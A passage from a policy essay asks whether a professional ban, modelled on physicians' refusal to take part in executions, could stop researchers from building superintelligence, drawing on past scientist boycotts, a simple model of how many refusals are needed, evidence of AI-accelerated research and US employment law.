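The pledge probably had more effect in Congress than in the laboratories. General James Abrahamson, who ran the program, complained in 1986 that the signature drive was "having a lot of impact". Congress later tried to cut $2 billion from the $5.7 billion that Reagan wanted for 1988. But the pledge was one of several setbacks for the program. In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the physicists' main professional body, concluded that it would take at least ten years of research to find out whether lasers and similar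 weapons could provide an effective defense. Congressional staff who followed the debate told Nadis they couldn't separate the effect of the pledge from that of the other setbacks.

Mathematicians tried to act through their association. Shulman, in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*, reports that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted, and 57 percent backed a resolution to lend no support to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a U.S. missile-defense program. Under the resolution, people representing the society were not to seek missile-defense money, but members could still apply on their own.

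Nadis thought an earlier refusal had worked much better. In 1957, 18 prominent West German scientists declared they would not work on nuclear weapons, and Nadis credited them with stopping a government bomb project. That seems to give them too much credit, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make such weapons.

### Anthropologists against the Human Terrain System

The US Army's Human Terrain System placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan to advise commanders about the local population. Opponents formed the Network of Concerned Anthropologists in August 2007 (Rothstein 2008), and anthropology's main association condemned the program that October.

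The board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) objected that people in a war zone can't freely refuse to talk to a researcher who arrives with soldiers, and warned that commanders could use the answers to choose targets. Either would violate the association's code, which requires informed consent and forbids harm to the people studied. The board called the program "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise".

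The board deliberately condemned only one program, not all work for the military. Four days later, a commission of the same association published the results of a two-year inquiry into such work. The American Anthropological Association's *Final Report* (2007) does "not recommend non-engagement" and gives examples of acceptable jobs, such as teaching soldiers about other cultures. An anthropologist could therefore oppose the Human Terrain System without opposing the Army, much as a doctor can accept the AMA's rule and still favor the death penalty.

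An anthropologist who joined the program anyway faced no hearing, because the American Anthropological Association had stopped judging ethics complaints in 1995. It did so on the advice of a commission whose reasons would apply to many voluntary bodies. The *Final Report of the Commission to Review the AAA Statements on Ethics* found that no complaint had ever reached a final hearing and that the association had never punished anyone. The association could not afford to hold fair hearings and might have been sued over unfair ones. Members had never agreed to the code when they joined, and the code specified no penalties.

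The Army expanded the program from five planned teams to 26 within about a year. *Turnaround* (Green 2015), an article in a US military journal, describes hiring standards that were "minimal to nonexistent", with some recruits not interviewed. The people the program attracted ranged from well qualified to completely unqualified. The hiring of unqualified people resembles Missouri's reliance on a poorly qualified execution doctor, but Green blames haste and high salaries, not the anthropologists' opposition.

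The Army also didn't need anthropologists in particular. *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (CounterPunch, 2015), a critical account, describes a 2010 staff of more than 500 that included retired Special Forces soldiers as well as academics.

In 2009, when the program was near its peak, the association issued a longer report that said the program was not a legitimate use of anthropology. The Army closed it in September 2014, after spending almost $800 million. Inside Higher Ed attributed the closure to a lack of ground forces for the teams to work with, not to the ethical objections. The association's director, Ed Liebow, said the debate had convinced "a very large majority" of members that the work was irresponsible. If he was right, most anthropologists accepted the norm, but the program continued without them.

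### The scientist who edited babies' genes

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. Other scientists called the experiment "monstrous" and shut He out of their meetings and journals, but only after the births. Several American scientists later acknowledged that they had known of his plans.

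He Jiankui's university fired him, according to The Verge (2019). In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted him and two of his collaborators. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reported that he also received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.

The main charge was practicing medicine illegally. The court found that none of the three was qualified to carry out the experiment, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Gene-Editing Scientist He Jiankui Jailed for 3 Years*. Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison* adds that they had forged ethics documents.

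Biophysicists don't need a license to do research, but doctors need one to treat patients, and He Jiankui's experiment involved patients. Prosecutors could therefore use medicine's licensing rules against him. They would struggle to use such rules against someone who trains a superintelligence, because training a model doesn't normally involve work that requires a license.

### Mirror-image bacteria

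The campaign against mirror life is the nearest scientific parallel to a refusal to build superintelligence, since it also aims to stop something that doesn't exist yet. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognize it, and it could spread unchecked.

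In December 2024, 38 researchers asked their colleagues not to create mirror life. Doing so was probably at least a decade away, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). The call carried weight because some of the researchers were giving up their own work. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had already stopped her research toward a mirror cell, ITC.ua reported.

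The campaign spread quickly in 2025:

- **February:** after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would pose no severe risk.
- **UNESCO:** its International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- **October:** the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a research institute, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders.

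Funders have been slower to act than to sign. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, went only as far as adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium.

It is hard to tell whether everyone is complying, partly because the line between permitted and condemned work is unclear. Supporters of the 2025 statement wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist whose long-term goal was mirror life. But WHO (2026) says scientists have begun early work toward mirror bacteria. Both could be right, because researchers also make mirror-image molecules for other purposes, including new drugs. By March 2026, laboratories had built mirror enzymes that can copy mirror-image genetic material, according to a United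 Nations advisory board quoted in BBC Science Focus.

A researcher could help assemble most of a mirror bacterium this way without ever deciding to create one. The small-town doctor Atul Gawande interviewed became involved in executions through similar small steps. The AMA eventually addressed the problem by listing forbidden acts, and mirror biology will probably need such a list too.

The restraint has held so far, but under easy conditions. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, no company depends on selling one, and biologists who give up the idea can build careers on other work. Even so, supporters writing in Think Global Health called self-restraint "not enough" and wanted governments to act. Frontier labs already earn billions of dollars from AI, so a voluntary halt at those labs would face much more resistance.

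### The boycott of KAIST

AI researchers came closest to a profession-level sanction in 2018, when they threatened to cut off KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities.

1. In February KAIST opened a research center for AI and national defense with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. Local media reported that it would develop autonomous weapons, including unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.
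2. From early March Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Australia, asked KAIST what the center would do. He received no assurances.
3. Walsh gathered more than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries, among them Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they announced a boycott of every part of the university. It would last until the president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".
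4. The letter became public on April 4. The signers would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or work on its research programs, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. KAIST replied within hours that it had no plans for such weapons. Walsh said that some questions remained unanswered, as CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’* reported.
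5. The president gave the commitment Walsh wanted, and on April 9 Walsh called off the boycott.

Fifty people were enough because they could refuse to visit or work with KAIST. It wanted to be a world-class research university, which is difficult without visitors and partners from abroad. A less famous researcher who was willing to come could hardly have replaced Hinton. Hanwha had much less to lose from professors' disapproval. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, the boycotters believed the company had already developed cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry robot.

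The signers of the boycott also asked for very little. KAIST didn't have to close the center, end its partnership with Hanwha or let anyone inspect the work. It had denied from the start that it meant to build autonomous weapons, and if that was true, the boycott produced a public promise but stopped no research. If KAIST did mean to build them, the signers had no way of finding out whether it kept the promise, and the term "meaningful human control" is vague enough that they could disagree about what it required.

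The penalty would also have fallen on the wrong people, since a KAIST chemist with no connection to weapons would have lost foreign collaborators along with everyone at the center. Threatening a whole institution puts pressure on its president, but medicine's sanctions apply to the doctor who did the work. To copy medicine's approach, AI researchers would have to identify the individuals involved and refuse to work with them wherever they went.

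### A pledge that nobody enforced

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill people without a human decision. Signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. More than 2,400 people and over 150 organizations, including Google DeepMind, signed.

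The 2018 pledge went further than the Future of Life Institute's earlier campaign because it committed the signers themselves. In 2015, the institute and Walsh released an open letter calling for a ban, and thousands of researchers signed it (Future of Life Institute, 2018). A researcher could sign that letter and keep doing the work until governments acted. The same is true of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

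Still, a signer who broke the promise faced no penalty, and the institute had no way to check. Most signers probably gave up little, since they had no plans to build weapons. People and companies that did have such plans could decline to sign, and they went on helping armed forces develop autonomous weapons.

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. When Google's part in it became widely known in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts that managers resisted at first and that several employees resigned. Then, in June, the company decided not to renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

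Google gave the employees what they asked for, but the Pentagon kept its program. Other contractors, notably Palantir, took over analyzing the drone footage, so Google's withdrawal made no difference to the people under the drones.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google removed the commitment on weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. He had personally signed the 2018 pledge. The change didn't necessarily break that pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but it removed the broader rule that Google's staff had won.

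In April 2026 more than 580 Google employees signed a new letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. The signers included over 20 directors and vice-presidents, as well as senior DeepMind researchers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The employees argued that the Pentagon would run Google's AI on networks cut off from the outside, where the company couldn't see how anyone used it, so they would have to trust the military not to use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

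The Google workers who urged their CEO to refuse classified Pentagon work may already have been too late. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* mentions a media report that Google had by then reached an agreement. It reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Miller (2026) in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. More than 600 people had signed the appeal by the end of the month, but Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract.

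Fewer people signed in 2026 than in 2018, though many of the 2026 signers were more senior. Google had also removed the rule they could have held it to. Nolan judges that the staff's leverage now appears limited. In both letters, the signers asked managers to turn down a contract, which is a smaller personal sacrifice than refusing to do the work. The 2018 resignations were a stronger signal, but only a few people resigned.

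Protesting employees at Microsoft had some success in 2025, though outside reporting probably mattered more. That August, *The Guardian* and its partners revealed that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services in September. Employees had campaigned against the company's Israeli military contracts for months, and Microsoft fired several of them over their protests.

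### Why fifty signatures achieved more than twelve thousand

Whether the signers could be replaced mattered more than how many signed. Most professors in the top physics departments signed the missile-defense pledge, but the program could turn to engineers, contractors and other grant applicants. The Army could fill its teams with people who weren't anthropologists. Missouri, by contrast, wrote to 298 anesthesiologists while a court required it to hire one, and none agreed.

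Refusal is easier to organize in a small field, because its members know one another and notice who hasn't joined. This has helped the campaign against mirror life, which began with people who understood the techniques and could have used them. Organizing a refusal to build autonomous weapons is harder, because many ordinary engineers can contribute to them.

Having one target with the power to agree also helped. KAIST's president could end the boycott with a letter, and Google's managers could let a contract expire. The 2018 weapons pledge was addressed to everyone, so nobody in particular had to respond. But a single target can give in without ending the work, as Google did over Maven.

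Whoever controlled the money and the jobs usually had the advantage. The Pentagon could reward physicists who ignored the pledge, while the pledge's organizers had nothing to offer those who kept it. Google's employees depended for their jobs on the company they were trying to restrain. Funders could give biologists who oppose mirror life the advantage by refusing to fund it, a sanction that doesn't require licensing.

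The researchers who could build superintelligence are in some ways better placed than the physicists of 1985. They are relatively few, and employers compete hard to hire them. But they also depend on those employers for their salaries and the computers they need. If the staff of one frontier lab refused, they might persuade it to stop, as Google's staff did in 2018, but another lab could then hire the people who hadn't refused.

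## What would a ban on AI work forbid, and how many refusals would it need?

A ban on work toward superintelligence would first have to define that work, which is harder than defining a doctor's part in an execution. An execution has a date, a place and a short list of tasks, and a doctor who agrees to help knows what the work is for and who will die. Work toward superintelligence takes years and involves thousands of people, most of whom also do ordinary AI research, and nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous.

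Campaigners haven't settled on a definition of superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is about AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, defined superintelligence more loosely in its announcement, as AI that can outperform all humans on "most" cognitive tasks, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but couldn't run a company might meet the announcement's definition but not the statement's.

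The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that he didn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until superintelligence is proven safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor rules are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's answer works for a public campaign, which can leave the details to legislators, but not for a professional rule, because someone who could lose a career for breaking it needs to know which acts to avoid.

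Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement and recorded this exchange, reads it narrowly, as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, meaning the last direct step. The AMA's rule on executions also covers people who help.

### A draft list of forbidden acts

The AMA starts with a general definition and then gives examples. A version for AI, drafted here only as an illustration, could define taking part in building superintelligence as any act that would:

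- directly produce a superintelligent system
- help or supervise someone else in producing one, or add to their ability to do so
- start a process that could produce one without further human decisions

In the examples below, a "covered run" is a training run that could produce superintelligence.

| Subject | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting, running or supervising a covered run | Training specialized systems, such as weather models |
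| Self-improvement | Letting an AI system train its successor without a person approving each step | Using AI to write ordinary software |
| Methods | Developing techniques for a covered run | Studying how existing models work |
| Hardware | Installing or maintaining computers for a covered run | Designing general-purpose chips |
| Testing | Measuring a model so that its developer can decide how to continue a covered run | Testing a finished model to warn the public |
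| Advice | Consulting for a team that is preparing a covered run | Testifying to a court or legislature about the risks |
| Safety | Making a covered run reliable enough to go ahead | Helping to contain or shut down a dangerous system |

The AMA's rules also cover benefits from an execution. The AMA permits a condemned prisoner to donate organs only if the prisoner decided to before conviction, and it bars doctors from suggesting a change in the method of execution to make donation easier. A similar clause could let a medical researcher use a drug discovered by a forbidden AI system, as long as the researcher had no part in planning the system.

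Every item on the list depends on someone being able to tell which runs the ban covers. For executions, a court order settles the question. For AI, there are at least three possible tests, and each has a serious flaw.

A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but models also improve because of better methods, so a limit that looks safe today could miss a dangerous model next year. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent much of the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic, whose models had begun to improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change.

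A developer can measure a model's abilities only after at least partly training it. If a ban is defined by those abilities, the staff will already have done the forbidden work by then.

Many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so a ban based on the purpose of the work would cover nearly everything they do. They could also escape it by announcing a different aim.

### Three jobs that test the list

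Training a frontier model looks like the clearest case of work that a ban would forbid. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If any job in AI corresponds to placing the needle in an execution, it is probably his. But OpenAI began training a new model on August 28, 2026, and described it as significantly more powerful than the best one it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. An engineer on that project could honestly say that it was one more step, like the model before it, and engineers on later models could say the same, even about a model for which it turned out to be wrong.

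Coxon's resignation post suggests a narrower target. He asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to "kick off a superintelligent RL run" without rigorously understanding the system's mind (quoted in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by rewarding success. Starting such a run is a single act on a particular day, so a rule could specify it, but that rule would not cover the years of research that make the run possible.

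A chip designer is harder to place. The general definition forbids adding to someone's ability to build superintelligence, which would cover the designer, but the table allows general-purpose chips. The exemption seems fair, because a designer can't know what every buyer will do. It also leaves out a contribution that may matter almost as much as the researchers' own. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

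progress in software ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute is the computing power a lab uses to test ideas. By this formula, a lab's progress speeds up by 46 percent if it doubles its research labor and by 37 percent if it doubles its research compute. The exponents are estimates, but researchers clearly need chips to find out which of their ideas work.

The draft's list does not work for safety research at a frontier lab. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The draft would let him study existing models but forbid him to make a covered run reliable enough to go ahead. Work on a method for getting a model to follow instructions may well do both. The AMA solved a similar problem with sedatives by asking whether the drug is part of the execution procedure. Safety work at a frontier lab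 is often part of the procedure for training and releasing a model, so applying the same test would rule out much of it.

Forbidding safety work could also make a covered run more dangerous if the lab went ahead anyway. The labs already have few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people who focus on making AI safe might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. Exempting safety staff from the ban could avoid this problem, but a lab could then call more of its researchers safety staff.

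A workable ban would probably cover only the acts in the middle of the list, which are starting or supervising a covered run and letting AI systems train their successors unsupervised. Researchers could understand such a rule and notice when a colleague broke it. But it would apply to few people, and the rest could keep preparing the run for anyone willing to start it.

### How many people have to refuse?

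The arithmetic of refusal is simple enough to put in a small model, which is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that N people are qualified for a kind of work, that a share w of them stay willing to do it despite the ban, and that the work needs k people. The ban stops the work only if

wN < k

If the work needs k people and N are qualified, a ban succeeds only when the share of qualified people willing to do it falls below k/N. A ban is therefore most likely to succeed when few people are qualified and the work needs many of them.

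Executions are close to the worst case for a ban that depends on refusals, because each one needs only one or two doctors. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) counted 1,082,187 licensed doctors. If an execution needs two, the ban works only when all but one of them refuse. Even if each of the 27 death-penalty states wanted two doctors of its own, they would need only 54, or about one doctor in 20,000.

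Missouri's search for an anesthesiologist could have failed even if hundreds had been willing. The state wrote to 298 anesthesiologists and none agreed. If 1 percent of all anesthesiologists had been willing, and the 298 were a random sample, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of getting no volunteers. The anesthesiologists' society had 40,000 members at the time, and 1 percent of them would have been 400 people.

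A frontier lab needs far more than two people, though good figures for research staff are hard to find. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* put OpenAI's workforce across all departments at roughly 4,500 and said the company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. Research made up only 7 percent of OpenAI's open positions and 12 percent of Anthropic's, according to Epoch AI's *Go-to-market is the top hiring category at OpenAI and Anthropic*. If 7 percent of 8,000 employees did research, OpenAI would have 560 researchers. This rough estimate is probably too low, because sales jobs have taken up a growing share of the company's openings (28 percent, up from 18 percent a year earlier).

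Suppose also that the lab could continue with half of its researchers, and that 5,000 people in the world could do the job. Both numbers are guesses.

| Case | Qualified (N) | Needed (k) | The work stops if the willing share falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One execution | 1,082,187 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| One lab, before it can hire replacements | 560 | 280 | 50% |
| One lab, hiring from the whole field | 5,000 | 280 | 5.6% |

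If the lab really has three times as many researchers and needs three times as many, the last figure rises to about 17 percent. With any of these numbers, a ban on AI work needs much less agreement than a ban on executions. But if the lab has time to recruit, most of the field still has to refuse. A sudden walkout needs only a little over half of one lab's researchers, and it works until the lab can replace them. The anesthesiologists who withdrew from Michael Morales's execution had the same advantage because only hours were left before the deadline.

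The model's weakest assumption is that work stops below k. A lab that loses researchers is more likely to slow down than stop. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab that lost half its research labor but kept all its computers would progress at 68 percent of its old pace. If it lost nine-tenths, it would progress at 28 percent. A lab that lost half its research labor but doubled its research compute would keep 93 percent of its pace. The formula may be unreliable for losses that large, but it suggests that a partial refusal would delay the work and would not prevent it by itself.

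### AI that does the researchers' work

AI is also reducing the number of people a lab needs. Alphabet said that by 2026 AI was generating half of Google's new code. According to The Information, an OpenAI researcher said in July that GPT-5.6, which the company has since surpassed, was better at AI research than most human interns.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much this matters. METR spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

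The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

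Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure and puts AI's share below half once computing power is counted. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas, so some of the credit belongs to that computing power. The lower share matters less for a ban on people than it might seem, because extra computing power also lets a lab keep its pace with fewer researchers.

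A July note published by METR (2026) allows a rough estimate of how far k has fallen. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has multiplied their code output by eight. Under a standard economic formula, each researcher gets about 2.8 (8^0.5) times as much done. Other assumptions in the note, such as AI helping less with the most important code, give 2.3 to 2.7. The note was one researcher's view, and others at METR disagreed, partly because AI may just write longer code.

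If the 2.8 figure is right, a lab that once needed 280 researchers to keep up a certain pace would now need about 100. Hiring from a field of 5,000, the lab could keep that pace as long as at least 2 percent of the field were willing to do the work, down from 5.6 percent. A walkout would have to include 82 percent of the lab's 560 researchers, instead of half, to slow it below that pace.

This somewhat overstates the damage to a ban. Rival labs have the same tools, so a lab that needs to stay competitive can't just keep to its old pace. And if AI mainly multiplies each researcher's output, the lab loses all of that output when the researcher leaves. The damage becomes much greater once AI can do research without human researchers.

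Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that its AI, Claude, would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations often fail, but if this one is even roughly right, a lab would soon need only the few people who control the computers and decide what to run on them, and k would be about as small as it is for an execution.

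### How many researchers are refusing now?

Very few researchers have refused so far, although many are worried. The 2025 statement, which had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute's announcement lists about two dozen prominent signers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. None of those listed was working at a frontier lab, and there seems to be no published count of signers who worked at one.

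*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, did come from inside the labs. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. The letter warns that AI research could soon be automated and could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that work.

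The signers promised nothing about their own conduct. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who could slow their own companies' work without waiting for the government. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, explained in a comment on the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signers would have been more than enough to stop a lab of the size in the model if they had all been researchers there and had all walked out.

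Surveys of AI researchers show concern too, but they are old. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. The figure was 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers about what work they would refuse, as Farber and colleagues surveyed doctors about lethal injection.

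Several researchers have resigned from frontier labs in recent years with public warnings, mostly about OpenAI. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew particular attention because of his colleagues' reactions. He wrote that both of his employers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed publicly, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

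Both men were still Anthropic employees when they wrote this. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Researchers' willingness to do the work therefore depends less on how dangerous they think it is than on whether they think it would stop without them. Coxon asked colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He urged them to call for different conditions but didn't ask them to quit.

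Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. He wasn't sure of the answer. A professional ban might matter most to people who are similarly unsure, because it would give them reason to believe that others would also refuse.

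A resignation also doesn't always reduce the number of people doing the work, because the researcher may join another lab. Coxon had already left OpenAI once, for Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, whose research helped make today's chatbots possible, moved from Google to OpenAI in June 2026.

### Could stigma make more of them refuse?

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who wants people to shun AGI researchers, thinks the pressure will come from the public. In 2023 he predicted that AI would provoke moral outrage by taking people's jobs, producing disturbing sexual content, or helping terrorists and criminals to kill. People with no interest in extinction risk could then come to see AI research itself as evil. The field would lose talent, suppliers and money, as investors avoided AI companies the way many already avoid tobacco and weapons. Governments would find it much easier to pass laws and agree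 on treaties, as he thinks they did with human cloning.

Stigma would reduce both w and N in the model, because some people would refuse the work and others would never train for it. One reader who agreed with Miller thought this was already happening, since many talented people who fear extinction had stayed out of the field. Stigma may also work better against AI research than against executions, because secrecy laws don't hide the names of AI researchers.

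His critics made several objections:

- **Money:** advanced AI is so profitable that companies will keep improving it whatever people think. Human cloning promised much less, and its gains were uncertain.
- **Definition:** "doing AI" is a much vaguer category than using human stem cells, and computers are useful in every part of the economy.
- **National security:** at least one government will decide that it needs AGI.
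- **Aim:** the outrage will be about the misuse of ordinary AI systems, so it won't lead to the coordinated measures that would actually slow the dangerous work.

Miller answered that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that public hostility has crushed other promising fields, such as behavior genetics. On national security, he said the United States was the only serious competitor in 2023, so American companies could end the race by stopping. This argument holds only while no other country catches up.

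The objection about money looks strongest so far, because investors don't yet treat AI companies like tobacco companies. Three years after Miller's prediction, OpenAI was planning to nearly double its staff, and Anthropic was reportedly preparing a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion.

The public is uneasy about superintelligence. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the 2025 statement, 64 percent thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark cited this to claim that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95 percent presumably includes people with no opinion. The 64 percent figure is a better measure, though it comes from an organization that campaigns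 for a ban.

People can want a technology held back without thinking its builders immoral. Most people, for example, want strict rules for nuclear power stations but don't despise the engineers. Some religious leaders do object to the work on moral grounds. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the statement, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Finding out how many people agree with him would take a different kind of poll, such as one that asked whether they would mind a son or daughter working at a frontier lab.

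Miller allowed up to 20 years for the backlash, which is about how long stigma takes to shrink a field by discouraging students. Labs may need far fewer researchers long before then. Stigma could still matter if it quickly changed the minds of people who already have the skills, and Coxon's colleagues suggest that some are open to persuasion. The researchers at KAIST's partner institutions acted within weeks, but they were giving up visits to another university, not their jobs.

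## Would the law protect AI researchers who refuse?

In most of the United States, a company can legally fire an AI researcher for refusing to help build superintelligence. By contrast, federal law lets prison staff who object to executions refuse to attend them without losing their jobs. Labor law gives some protection to AI researchers who refuse as a group, but they also risk breaking antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree not to do.

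### The right to refuse an execution

Congress added a conscience clause to the federal death penalty law in 1994. The clause, in section 3597 of Title 18 of the US Code, bars employers from requiring staff to attend or take part in a federal execution against their moral or religious convictions. It covers employees of state corrections departments, the Department of Justice, the federal Bureau of Prisons and the US Marshals Service, and people who work for them under contract. Taking part includes preparing the prisoner or the equipment and supervising others who do. The clause also applies to prosecutions, so a Justice Department lawyer who opposes the death penalty can decline to work on a capital case.

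The Department of Justice's *Death Sentences Procedures* (2024) also lets medical professionals refuse to take part in an execution if they consider it contrary to medical ethics, and they don't have to prove that the AMA agrees. The AMA's ban therefore carries some legal weight at federal executions, since professionals can cite it as a reason to refuse, but it isn't a basis for punishing anyone.

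The federal clause does not cover state executions. But Atul Gawande, as quoted by ProCon, wrote in 2006 that states had affirmed the right of doctors and nurses to refuse to take any part in executions, even if they work for a prison.

The federal clause is fairly weak. It stops an employer from making participation a condition of the job, but it sets no penalty and doesn't mention promotions, so a rule like it might not have helped Kim Thorburn at San Quentin.

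A legislature could write a similar clause for AI that forbids labs from requiring anyone to work on a training run that could produce superintelligence. Because labs could give the work to someone else, they would probably fight the clause less than a ban, but it would also do little to stop the work.

### Refusing an assignment at an AI company

A researcher can always quit, but refusing one assignment and keeping the job is much harder, because most American employers can fire people for any reason or none unless a law or contract forbids it. Lawyers call this employment at will, and Montana is the only state that has abandoned it.

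US employers can generally fire workers at will, but most states make an exception if the firing would defeat a clear public policy. In 1959, for example, a California court let a union official sue after the union fired him for refusing to lie to a legislative committee.

The closest precedent for an AI researcher is probably *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980). Grace Pierce, a doctor who worked in drug research, refused to keep working on a diarrhea medicine for infants because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She said giving it to children would violate her Hippocratic Oath. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

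The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, but it ruled against Pierce. The oath didn't clearly forbid the research, and the company couldn't test the drug on people without the government's permission. The judges also thought that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project went ahead.

An AI researcher would have an even weaker case, because no professional code in computing forbids work on superintelligence. A specific rule like the AMA's might help in New Jersey. It probably wouldn't in California, where most American frontier labs are based, because courts there look for public policy in constitutions, statutes and regulations.

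Federal safety rules let workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill them, and a superintelligence might well kill the people who built it. But this protection applies only when the danger is too urgent to wait for an inspector, and a training run that lasts for months leaves time to call one.

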